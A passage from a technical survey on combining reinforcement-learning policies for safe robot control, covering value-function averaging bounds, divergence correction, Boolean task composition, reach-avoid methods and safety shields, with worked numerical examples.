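$$C(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\tfrac12 D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s')\big) + \max_{a'} C(s',a')\Big]$$

The *Rényi divergence* of order 1/2, for a finite set of actions, is

$$D_{1/2}(\pi_1\|\pi_2) = -2\ln\sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)}$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if they have no action in common. (The published lemma omits the factor ½ that appears in its proof, which makes the bound looser but still valid.) The term C adds up the disagreement the robot could meet after taking action a, assuming it moves towards as much disagreement as possible.

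The right-hand inequality means that the average never underestimates the true value. Any error is an overestimate, because each part's value is calculated as if that part will choose all the later moves. If only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0), later moves don't matter and the average is exact. *Lever* (2026), a method for reusing policies by adding their value functions, uses γ = 0 in its main experiments. For deep reinforcement learning, it combines policies differently and describes the results as approximations.

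### A conflict that neither part foresees

Suppose a robot can take action a, which leads into a side passage, or action b, which ends the run with a reward of −1 for both parts. In the passage, the robot must turn left or right. Turning left delivers the parcel but drops the robot down the stairs, while turning right is safe but misses the delivery.

| | Task part | Avoidance part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
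| Reward for turning left | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Reward for turning right | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Value of action a, according to the part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of action b | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each part values action a at 0, because its calculation assumes that its own preferred turn will follow. The average is also 0, so the combined controller chooses a over b. But under the averaged reward both turns are worth −5, so the true value of a is −5 and b is much better.

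Entropy regularization makes the mistake less frequent but does not eliminate it. At a temperature of 1, a robot using the averaged values enters the passage 73% of the time and turns left there half the time, so it falls down the stairs in about 37% of runs. The best policy for the averaged reward enters the passage only 3.5% of the time. The avoidance part on its own also enters the passage 73% of the time, but it almost always turns right and falls in about 3 runs out of 100,000.

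The true value of a is now −4.31, which includes a bonus of 0.69 for the random turn. The correction C for action a is also 4.31, so the lower bound matches the true value in this case. But a designer would have to compute C to know this, and the averaged values alone don't show the conflict.

Haarnoja and colleagues also bound the return that the combined policy loses compared with the best policy for the averaged reward. The bound D adds up C over the actions that the combined policy is likely to take:

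$$D(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{avg}}}\big[C(s',a') + D(s',a')\big]$$

In the example, the combined policy loses 1.87, and the bound allows a loss of up to 3.15. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the bound to be quite loose in general. They note that two different deterministic policies have infinite divergence, which suggests that policies with some randomness combine better.

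Their experiments only partly support this. In simulation, they combined a policy that pushes a cylinder to a given x position with one that pushes it to a given y position. The combined random policies left the cylinder 0.09 to 0.15 from its target on average, and combinations of deterministic policies from one standard algorithm did about as well, at 0.09 to 0.19. The two goals hardly conflict, so this was an easy case for averaging.

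An experiment on a real robot arm combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. Each policy and the combination had ten runs. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in three runs, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combination stacked them every time without a collision, but with only ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision probability is about 26%.

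### The exact correction and its cost

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call averaging "optimistic" and show how to remove the error completely. For a reward that gives weight b to the first task and 1 − b to the second, the exact value function is bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C_b, where at a temperature of 1

$$C_b(s,a) = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\ln \sum_{a'} \pi_1(a'|s')^{b}\,\pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\, e^{-C_b(s',a')}\Big]$$

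Haarnoja and colleagues take the worst case over later actions. This correction instead weights each later action by its probability under both parts and by how much conflict follows it. For the robot at the passage, it subtracts 4.31 from the value of action a and nothing from that of b, which restores the right choice.

Learning the correction requires no new experience with the task, and the robot doesn't need to have recorded both rewards during training. But each pair of policies requires an additional function that depends on the state, the action and the weight b. With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral that the algorithm has to estimate from samples. Hunt and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of tasks but say that the correction becomes significantly harder to estimate with more than two. They also tried learning it only for b = ½ and multiplying by 4b(1 − b)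 for other weights. They admit that the assumptions behind this shortcut are unjustified, but it worked almost as well in most of their tests.

Those tests included tasks designed to make averaging fail. In one, a moving point could reach a place worth 1 to the first part, another worth 1 to the second, or a third worth 0.75 to both. With equal weights the third was best, but each part's policy headed for its own reward. Both policies initially moved down and to the left, so their average did too, and the policies conflicted only later. The corrected controller went to the shared reward instead. It also found better solutions than averaging for a simulated arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker. When the walker's two goals were in different places and it could reach only one, averaging left it between them.

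A more cautious alternative is *generalized policy improvement*, which re-evaluates each old policy under the new reward and uses the larger value for each action. The resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as any of the old ones. For the robot at the passage, both old policies would earn about −5 after action a, so this method favours b. It requires training data that record the rewards for all the tasks. It also did poorly on a grid version of the three-reward task, where the best policy resembled neither part.

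In their comparison, Hunt and colleagues credit generalized policy improvement, but not averaging, with a bounded loss. This is consistent with Haarnoja's theorem if "bounded" means a limit that holds for every pair of parts, because the divergence in that theorem can grow without limit.

### Bounds for other combinations

*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) extends these results to a wide class of functions for combining rewards. It allows random dynamics and rewards that differ in any state, with or without entropy regularization. If the new reward is a suitable function F of the old rewards, applying F to the old value functions bounds the new value function on one side, and a correction term gives the bound on the other.

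Whether the estimate is an upper or lower bound depends on the function. The maximum, used for "or", never overestimates the true value, as with the red, purple and blue states. An average or a minimum, used for "and", never underestimates it. Using the minimum as the new reward does not help the robot at the passage, because both turns would then be worth −10, while the minimum of the two parts' values for action a would still be 0. The same class of functions includes negation, which belongs with the methods for combining learned value functions by AND, OR and NOT.

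The correction term is itself the optimal value function of an auxiliary task, whose reward in each state and action measures how far F fails to fit the dynamics there. One can therefore limit it without solving that task:

$$C(s,a) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a} r_C(s,a)$$

This limit is easy to compute but can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, the one-time loss of about 4.3 from the conflict in the passage gives a limit of about 430. Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the return lost by a policy based on F. Like Haarnoja and colleagues, they add up the corrections along the policy's path. Another version of the two-sided bounds allows for small errors in the parts' values, which matters for guarantees that rely on learned functions.

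They tested the one-sided "or" bound as an aid to training on a small grid. When they corrected the network's values only at the moment of choosing an action, the agent soon earned high rewards, but its values kept violating the bound long after its performance had levelled off. They recommend monitoring these violations as well as the rewards, since a controller can perform well with inaccurate values.

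### From lost return to the probability of a fall

All these bounds concern return, but a designer with a risk threshold needs a bound on probability. One can convert between them if a fall has a known cost M in the combined reward and there is no discounting. Let V* be the value of the best policy, D the largest loss that the bound allows, and U the value that the best policy would have if falls cost nothing. The combined policy is worth at least V* − D, and at most U minus M times its probability of falling. Therefore

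$$P(\text{fall}) \;\le\; \frac{U - V^* + D}{M}$$

For the robot at the passage, U = 0.32, V* = −0.96, D = 3.15 and M = 5, so the bound guarantees only that the robot falls in at most 89% of runs. It actually falls in 37%. The exact correction reduces D to zero, which lowers the bound to 26%, but the best policy for the averaged reward still falls in 1.8% of runs, compared with 3 in 100,000 for the avoidance part alone. Adding the delivery reward changed which policy is best, so even a perfect combination can still break a threshold that the avoidance part met.

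A heavier penalty can make the conversion useful. If the avoidance part's penalty for a fall is 1,000 instead of 10, then M is 500 and the bound drops to just under 1%. This works because turning right still loses only 5 in the averaged reward, so D hardly changes. Discounting weakens the conversion again because it reduces the penalty for a late fall. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a fall after 500 steps is less than 1% of the penalty at the start.

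No finite penalty turns a bound on lost return into a hard safety property. To get such a property, the avoidance part has to exclude the left turn altogether by giving it a value of minus infinity. Averaging preserves this exclusion, because the average of minus infinity and any finite value is minus infinity. The robot would still enter the passage 73% of the time, but it would then always turn right and miss the delivery. If the task part excluded the right turn in the same way, the average value of action a would still be 0, which would lead the robot into a passage where it has no permitted action.

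## Combining learned value functions by AND, OR and NOT

An ordinary value function doesn't show which destination its values refer to, so combining two of them can lead a robot to a place that suits only one of its tasks. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) solve this by learning a separate value for every place where a run can end. A designer can then combine tasks by AND, OR and NOT without further training. However, NOT prevents the robot only from finishing in a region, and the robot may still cross that region on the way.

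### One value for each destination

Suppose a robot can finish in any of four rooms by choosing a "stay" action there. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. Finishing in a room that is correct for the task gives a reward of 2, and finishing in any other room gives −0.1. One part has learned to finish in a northern room and another to finish in a western room. A designer wants the robot to finish in a room that is both northern and western, and only the north-west room is both.

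The northern part's ordinary values describe the way to the north-east room, because it is closer, and the western part's describe the way to the south-west room. Neither part has any information about the north-west room. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use an *extended value function* Q(s,g,a), which is the return from taking action a in state s when the robot has to finish at goal g. During training, finishing anywhere other than g brings a very large penalty. The combination rules are

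$$Q_{1\,\text{OR}\,2}=\max\{Q_1,Q_2\},\qquad Q_{1\,\text{AND}\,2}=\min\{Q_1,Q_2\},\qquad Q_{\text{NOT}\,1}=(Q_{\text{all}}+Q_{\text{none}})-Q_1$$

where Q_all belongs to a task that asks for every goal and Q_none to a task that asks for none. The robot then takes the action with the highest value for any goal.

| Room | Steps away | North | West | Average | North AND west | NOT west |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
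| North-west | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.7 |
| North-east | 4 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.55 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| South-west | 4 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.55 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| South-east | 6 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 |

Taking the minimum of the values ranks the correct room highest, while averaging them ranks two rooms that each satisfy only one task above it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the combined values are exactly optimal if the tasks have the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics and differ only in their rewards for finishing. But the optimal policy for the combined reward may fail the task. For example, if the north-west room were 26 steps away, going there would be worth −0.6, so the robot would do better to go to a nearby wrong room, where finishing would be worth −0.5.

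*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that two learned functions, Q_all and Q_none, are enough for every combination. In a deterministic world, the best route to a given goal is the same in every task, and only the reward at the end differs. To combine tasks, one identifies the goals of the combined task, then uses Q_all for those goals and Q_none for the others. With 16 goals, the original method learns six functions instead of two, and the extra functions did not improve the final policies in the paper's experiments.

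### Regions that the robot may not cross

The route to a given goal is the same in every task, so adding a NOT cannot change it. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) gives the example of a waste truck that must keep out of residential zones when it carries hazardous waste. Under the original rules, "hazardous-waste plant AND NOT residential" only prevents the truck from ending its trip in a residential zone. Forbidding these zones permanently would not work either, because the truck also collects rubbish there.

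Leahy and colleagues define three kinds of path that end at a goal satisfying the task:

- A *pure* path enters no other labelled region on the way.
- A *minimum-violation* path enters as few other regions as possible.
- A *prioritized-safety* path never enters certain prohibited regions, and enters as few of the remaining regions as possible.

They train the parts with penalties that grow by a factor of η from one level to the next:

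| Event | Penalty for step cost c | With η = 20 and c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary step | c | 0.1 |
| Passing through a region that the task does not ask for | ηc | 2 |
| Passing through a prohibited region | η²c | 40 |
| Finishing where the task is not satisfied | η²c | 40 |
| Finishing at a goal other than g | η³c | 800 |

The proof requires η to be greater than L, the length of the longest route the robot might need, counting only the shortest suitable route between each pair of regions. The total penalty for a pure path is then at most Lc, which is less than the penalty of ηc for passing through a single unwanted region, so the robot prefers the pure path. Similarly, the total penalty for a path that spends every step in unwanted regions is at most Lηc, which is less than the penalty of η²c for one step in a prohibited region. In a deterministic world, η is therefore the number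 of extra steps the robot will take to stay out of a region. Leahy and colleagues note that a very large η slows training, and that a smaller value than the proof requires often works in practice.

### Two avoidance parts can send the robot in circles

The three combination rules preserve minimum-violation paths. The NOT formula doesn't work for prioritized safety, because the prohibited region needs its own penalty during training. Leahy and colleagues therefore train a separate part for each prohibition and rewrite every task so that NOT applies only to single regions. The waste truck needs six parts, one for each of five zone types and one for avoiding residential zones. Training policies for individual destinations would instead require M + 2N policies, where M is the number of collection areas and N is the number of plants.

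Combining two prohibitions can fail even when both parts are optimal. Suppose the robot can reach its goal through region C, through region D or by a longer route through region E, and the task prohibits C and D. The best route for the part that avoids C goes through D, and the best route for the part that avoids D goes through C. When the robot starts towards E, both parts give turning back a higher value than going on, because each stores only its own best route. The minimum of their values is then also higher for turning back, and the robot can go back and forth forever. Leahy and colleagues call this *chattering* and built a small grid world in which it happens. With minimum-violation parts, the robot in that grid went through D despite the prohibition. A single part trained to avoid both C and D went through E, as intended.

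The theorem for prioritized safety therefore holds only with one prohibition part at a time (which may cover several regions) or with a value function that stores additional routes. In the worst case, the number of routes doubles with each additional goal. The guarantee also requires a path that avoids every prohibited region. Without one, the robot may chatter even with a single prohibition part.

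Leahy and colleagues tested their method in three simulated environments:

- In a grid world with five actions, they computed optimal policies exactly.
- In a grid world that the robot observes through images, they trained a neural network for up to 2 million steps to reach objects. They then trained it for up to 2 million more with the penalties and for another 20,000 to 60,000 on closely spaced objects.
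- In a physics simulation, the robot received 96 distance readings and chose a force in two dimensions. Training took up to 4 million steps in random layouts and another million in the layout used for the demonstration.

With continuous actions, the combined controller takes the action of one part or the other in each state, never a blend. The published examples show the robot going around prohibited objects in all three environments. But they come from the best of four training runs with different random seeds, and the paper reports no rates of success or violation. The examples show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it fails.

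### What happens when the robot can slip

The proof compares paths that certainly enter a region with paths that certainly do not. Suppose instead that a 10-step route runs along the edge of a prohibited region, and the robot has a 1% chance of slipping into it for one step. A safe detour takes 15 steps. Let η be 20, which is larger than the length of either route, as the proof requires. With a step cost of 0.1, the penalty for entering the region is 40, so the short route carries an expected penalty of 0.4. The detour's extra steps add 0.5, so the optimal robot takes the short route. Over 100 trips, it has a 63% chance of entering the region at least once.

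With this penalty, the robot accepts a risk of up to 1.25% to save five steps, and up to 5% to save twenty. Raising η lowers these figures, though never to zero. A designer who knows all the probabilities can do better. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a penalty that makes the optimal policy minimize the probability of ending in an unsafe state:

$$\text{penalty} = (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

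D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish, and C is the *controllability*, which measures how much a change of policy alters the probability of finishing safely. If the robot has only the two routes above and a slip ends its run, D is 15 and C is 0.01. With rewards between −0.1 and 2, the formula gives a penalty of 3,150. In this example, a penalty of 50 already makes the detour better, which contradicts the theorem's further claim in *ROSARL* that every penalty below the formula's value fails. As C approaches zero, the formula's penalty grows without limit.

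Computing C requires the failure probabilities of all policies, so the practical algorithm omits C and estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values seen so far. In a random environment, the penalty then increases as the robot accidentally enters unsafe states, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a real robot near a stairwell.

Random dynamics also undermine the combination rules. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that each set of goals may have a different optimal action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no small collection of learned parts can cover them. They also retrained and combined value functions in a grid of rooms where each move slipped in a random wrong direction with probability up to 0.5. The combined policies stayed close to optimal when slips were rare and got worse as slips became more common.

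The original rules got worse faster than choosing between Q_all and Q_none, but this difference disappeared in an image-based environment with simpler tasks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that the NOT formula spreads approximation errors. If each learned value is wrong by at most ε, a minimum or maximum is also wrong by at most ε, but the NOT formula adds and subtracts three values and can be wrong by as much as 3ε.

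### Scoring a run by its worst moment

A robot that maximizes a sum can make up for a risk by saving time. Hamilton-Jacobi methods, which come from control theory, avoid this by scoring a run by its best or worst moment. Let r(s) be positive only at the goal, and q(s) positive only outside the hazard. For a policy that visits states s₀, s₁, and so on, the *reach*, *avoid* and *reach-avoid* values are

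$$V_R=\max_t r(s_t),\qquad V_A=\min_t q(s_t),\qquad V_{RA}=\max_t\min\Big\{r(s_t),\,\min_{\tau\le t}q(s_\tau)\Big\}$$

V_R is positive exactly when the robot reaches the goal, and V_A is positive exactly when it never enters the hazard. V_RA is positive exactly when the robot reaches the goal without entering the hazard first. In a deterministic world, the states where the best possible V_A is positive form the largest safe set. Reaching the goal sooner doesn't change any of these values, so there is no penalty for a detour, however long. Learning algorithms usually add a discount factor to make training converge, and the values are exact only in the limit as that factor approaches 1.

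*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares a reach-avoid objective with sums of costs on a particle moving in two dimensions. It calls the sums "proxies" for the property a designer wants, while the reach-avoid objective encodes that property exactly.

### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

A positive reach-avoid value does not guarantee safety after the robot has reached the goal. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, therefore study the *reach-always-avoid* task, in which the robot must reach the goal and never enter the hazard, even afterwards. The value of a run is the smaller of V_R and V_A. Computing the best reach value and the best avoid value separately, then taking the smaller one, can give a positive value for an impossible task.

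Their counterexample is a person with a bat who can either hit a piñata or avoid hitting a friend, but not both. The minimum of the separate values wrongly indicates that both are possible together, because each is possible alone. The same is true of the robot at the side passage and the aircraft with a minimum speed. At x = 0 and v = 1, the aircraft's best avoid value is 0.5 for the wall alone (q = 1 − x) and 0.5 for the minimum speed alone (q = v − 0.5), but −0.5 for both together, which it gets by braking to a standstill.

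Sharpless and colleagues prove that two steps give the exact value in a deterministic world. The designer first solves the avoid task, which gives the best avoid value V*_A(s) for every state. The next step is to solve a reach-avoid task with the same hazard and a modified goal reward:

$$\tilde r(s)=\min\{r(s),\,V^*_A(s)\}$$

Under the modified reward, reaching the goal counts only if the robot can still stay safe from there. If it reaches the goal when a fall is already unavoidable, r is positive but V*_A is not, so the modified reward is not positive.

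The avoid part can be reused unchanged, but the part that reaches the goal has to be trained for the new reward. In the Boolean task algebra, by contrast, combining tasks requires no new training. Visiting two goals also requires training for a new reward. Sharpless and colleagues describe a boat that can reach either of two islands but cannot cross between them against the current. The exact method gives credit for reaching one island only if the boat can still reach the other from there.

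The combined controller also needs memory, because the right action can depend on whether the robot has already reached the goal. Remembering the best goal reward and the lowest q so far is enough. In the proof, the controller follows the policy for reaching the goal as long as the next step would not lower the minimum of these two numbers and V*_A. Otherwise it takes the avoid policy's action. Switching to the avoid policy is safe because V*_A is the value that policy can achieve from that point.

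*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends these decompositions to a wider class of tasks and uses the resulting values to filter an unsafe policy on a small drone. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) studies the case where an adversary also acts on the system.

### The comparison with ten other methods

Sharpless and colleagues turned the theorem into a training algorithm and compared it with ten others, including Lagrangian methods, which add a weighted penalty for breaking a constraint. They tested the algorithms on four simulated machines: a hopping robot, a running robot, a wheeled robot among obstacles and an F-16 fighter. In one task, the F-16 had to fly through a flat target region and then turn away from a wall just behind it. Over 1,000 runs of each task, the new algorithm ranked first or second on every task in how often it achieved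 both objectives. Most of the other methods often achieved one objective, but few achieved both on the harder tasks.

The theorem does not guarantee these measured success rates. It assumes an exact avoid value, but the algorithm learns approximate values for the separate tasks and the combined task at the same time. The training runs for the avoid part start from states that the combined controller visits. Without this, the algorithm did no better than standard methods, because the avoid part could learn to stay safe in places irrelevant to the goal. A part trained entirely on its own may therefore have inaccurate values in the states that the combined controller visits.

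Sharpless and colleagues also added random disturbances to the running robot's velocities. In the reach-always-avoid task, the new algorithm's peak success rate was 8 to 22% above that of the next best method when noise was moderate or lower, but all methods did equally badly at the highest noise level. They say that guarantees under random dynamics need more work, because the average of a minimum differs from the minimum of averages.

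Because of this difference, a positive value no longer guarantees that the robot avoids the hazard. Suppose q at the worst moment of a run is 1 in 99% of runs and −1 in the other 1%. The average is 0.98, which is positive even though the robot enters the hazard in one run out of a hundred. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) instead computes the probability that the robot reaches its goal before it enters the hazard. A designer can compare this probability directly with a risk threshold. The paper proves that the probability equals the value function of a suitably defined sum of rewards, so standard reinforcement learning can estimate it.

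## Shields that check every action

When a designer averages value functions, a high task value can outweigh the avoidance value. A shield prevents this by determining which actions are permitted in the current state and letting the task policy choose only among those.

### How to build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) sets out the classical method. The method turns a safety property into an automaton and forbids an action only when the action could lead to a violation, according to *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026).

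Suppose a hospital robot moves both supplies and waste. After it visits the waste store, it must pass through the wash station before it enters the ward. An engineer can build a shield for this rule in four steps:

1. Write the rule as an automaton, a small machine that remembers only what the rule needs. This one has three states: clean, contaminated and violated. A visit to the waste store changes clean to contaminated, and the wash station changes it back. Entering the ward while contaminated leads to violated, which is permanent.
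2. Combine the automaton with a model of the building. Each combined state is a pair such as (lift, contaminated). The model lists what each action can lead to, without probabilities, and leaves out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as the contents of a parcel. From the waste store, the robot can take a service corridor to the wash station, or a lift that may stop at either the wash station or the ward. The robot has to get out where the lift stops.
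3. Find the pairs from which the robot can keep to the rule forever. The engineer starts with every pair that isn't violated and repeatedly removes those from which every action could lead out of the remaining set. This removes (lift, contaminated), because the lift may stop at the ward. It keeps (waste store, contaminated), because the corridor is safe.
4. In each remaining pair, permit only the actions that cannot lead out of the set. In the waste store, the shield permits the corridor but not the lift. A clean robot may still use the lift.

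Without the corridor, step 3 would also remove the waste store, and the shield would stop the robot from ever going there.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call the remaining states *winning*. They note that a single most permissive shield exists, which permits every action that any valid shield for the rule allows. Step 4 produces this shield. It forbids using the lift even if the lift stops at the ward only once in a million trips, whereas a shield with a risk threshold could permit it.

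A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call these pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions, which requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces any choice that isn't permitted. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action with the highest learned value. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm but can bias what it learns. For example, if a robot proposes the lift and the shield sends it to the corridor instead, it may credit the lift with the corridor's reward.

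### A guarantee that covers every policy

The proof that a shield works is short. The robot starts in a winning state, and every permitted action leads only to winning states, so the robot never leaves them. This holds however the policy chooses among the permitted actions, so Brorholt and colleagues can state the result for every policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, states it for any sequence of policies that a learning algorithm produces, which also covers a robot that is still training.

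A verified policy's certificate, by contrast, covers only that policy's own runs, which is why the coin toss in the two corridors was dangerous. A shield would replace the command to drive on towards the stairs, whichever policy issued it. It would also replace unsafe commands that came from badly averaged value functions. An inexact combination can still make the robot slow or useless, but the shield stops it from breaking the rule it enforces.

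A shield works here only if it acts on the combined action. If two controllers each have their own shield and the motors receive the average of their actions, that average may be a forbidden action, as with the two controllers at the pillar. A single shield after the averaging step would replace such an action.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes that the model includes every possible result of every action. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) points out that the exact probabilities don't matter. Listing too many results makes the shield stricter than necessary, while leaving one out can make it unsafe. In one of the paper's test mazes, the robot can slip with probability 0.1 and move two cells instead of one. If the model omitted the slip, the shield would let a robot two cells from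 a trap move toward it, and one such move in ten would end in the trap.

The shield also needs accurate information about the robot's state. If a sensor misses the visit to the waste store, the automaton stays in "clean" and the shield permits the lift. A designer who knows the sensors are limited can have the shield track every state the robot might be in and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. This makes the computation much larger, because even a maze with 37 states has about 137 billion possible sets of states.

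A third requirement is that some action is always permitted. This holds if the robot starts in a winning state, but some problems have no winning states. The aircraft that must stay above its minimum speed in front of a wall has none, so no shield can protect it. When the software by Pranger and Könighofer finds no permitted action, it allows the least risky ones. The robot can then continue, but without the guarantee.

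Every command also has to pass through the shield before it takes effect. The guarantee fails if a remote operator or a second program can control the motors directly, or if an engineer removes the shield after training. In the training scheme of Oh and colleagues, the policy receives the reward for the action the robot actually takes. A hospital robot that keeps proposing the lift therefore gets the same reward as one that proposes the corridor, so training doesn't teach it to avoid the lift.

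### One shield for each agent

A team of machines could be treated as one large machine with one shield, but the computation for that shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the machines would have to communicate. When Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute such a shield for a line of three cars, the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

In their example, the front car speeds up and slows down at random. Each follower observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Once a second, it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared. Every gap has to stay between 0 and 200 metres, and two cars that collide stop permanently.

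Giving each follower its own shield doesn't work at first. A car in the middle cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and once it has come to a standstill, it cannot control the gap in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore work forward from the back of the line. The last car has nothing behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it never hits the next car. The next car's shield can rely on this guarantee, and so on up the line. They prove that such shields keep the whole team safe under these conditions:

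- The local rules together imply the overall rule.
- Each shield relies only on the guarantees of agents that come earlier in a fixed order.
- Given those guarantees, each agent has a shield that works with what the agent can observe.
- In every state, some joint action satisfies all the shields.

A local shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the same shield worked for all nine followers in a line of ten cars. To compare the two methods directly, Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres. The central shield for three cars then took 78 minutes to compute, and the local shield took 3 seconds.

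The local rules were chosen by hand and can be stricter than the overall rule. In the second example, ten chemical production units pass material to one another. The overall rule is that no tank may overflow and that the two units supplying the customers may not run empty. One of those two units cannot be guaranteed not to run empty unless its own suppliers always have material. The local rules therefore forbid any of the ten tanks from running empty.

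### When agents rely on each other

The fixed order prevents circular reasoning. In an example from Adalat and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If each shield assumes that the other agent will choose 0, both shields permit 1, and the agents may choose (1, 1). If neither shield assumes anything, both permit only 0, which is safe but rules out (1, 0), the best pair for the team.

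Adalat and colleagues instead use a contract with one promise for each agent and check all the promises together. In this example, agent 2 promises always to choose 0, so agent 1 may choose either number. A contract passes the check if its promises together imply the overall safety rule and the team can keep them. The team can keep them only if it starts in a set of states where each agent has a non-empty list of actions and every combination of listed actions keeps the team in the set. The check passes with the lists {0, 1} for agent 1 and {0} for agent 2, but fails if both agents have {0, 1}.

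The agents then need no fixed order, and they need no communication if each can work out its own list from what it observes. However, the check has to cover the joint states of all the agents, so it loses much of the time that Brorholt and colleagues save by computing each shield separately.

In one of the six simulated tasks, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary local shield has to assume the other agents might walk away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If the other agents are guaranteed to stay on their plates, the runner's shield can let it through. In this task and two others, no set of ordinary local shields can enforce the chosen rule directly.

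Before training, a program generates candidate contracts and keeps those that pass the check. In the largest cases, it generated up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390. During training, another algorithm tries the certified contracts and favours those that have recently earned the team the most reward. It may change the contract only between episodes, because a state that is safe under one contract may be unsafe under another. For example, a runner behind a door could be trapped if a new contract released the other agents from their obligations.

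Adalat and colleagues report that, where ordinary local shields exist, teams with contracts earned more reward and approached the performance of a central controller with a central shield.

### Shields for parts of a map

Carr and colleagues use several shields for a single robot that cannot observe its exact position. They divide the map into regions and compute a shield for each. A region's model also includes the cells just across its border, so its shield never lets the robot step over the border into a trap. During a run, each shield checks only the robot's possible positions within its region. The robot may take only actions that all the shields permit.

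The theorem for this method states that no permitted action leads into a trap, provided that the regions cover the whole map and their models include all the robot's possible starting positions. It does not show that a permitted action always exists. Suppose the robot knows only that it is in one of two cells on either side of a border. If the only safe action is moving left in one cell and moving right in the other, the two shields have no permitted action in common. A single shield for the whole map would keep the robot from reaching this situation, but each regional shield checks actions against only its own cell.

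Dividing the map made larger problems solvable. Computing a single shield exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds in 5 of 16 test cases, while computing the regional shields took less than 10,000 seconds in every case. Carr and colleagues say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based approaches can. But among the cases whose size they list, the largest solved with regional shields has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest solved with a single shield.

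They also trained robots with five learning algorithms and reported these averages:

| | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Regional shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

With regional shields, the robots reached their goals less often during training than with a single shield, but they did equally well afterwards.

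### The cost to performance

A common objection to shields is that they stop a robot from learning to do its task well. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen if the shield is *perfect*, meaning that it changes an action only when the action could take the robot out of the largest safe set. (They use the term "safety filter", because their method does not require a finite model.)

If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the robot learns in a world where every action has a safe result. A policy that is already safe passes through the filter unchanged and earns the same reward with or without it. Any policy learned in the filtered world is also safe, as long as it runs through the same filter. The best reward in the filtered world therefore equals the best reward that any safe policy can earn. An algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary problems will also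 do so in the filtered world, provided that the dynamics and the filter don't change over time, rewards are bounded and training starts in the safe set.

The theorem does not cover how fast the robot learns, and it compares only safe policies. Even with a perfect shield, the delivery robot would lose 1.5 in value at the first junction, the difference between the short route and the safe one.

The line of cars shows a similar difference. Brorholt and colleagues measured the total gap between the cars, where lower is better. Shielded cars reached 26,435. A standard learning method with no shield and a heavy penalty for collisions reached 16,854 in its best run, in which the cars drove very close together and risked crashing. At the end of training, its total including penalties was still often above 100,000. Safety explains only part of the difference between the best results, because each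 shielded car learned to minimize its own gap rather than the total. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents had the better score, 172 compared with 291, where lower is again better.

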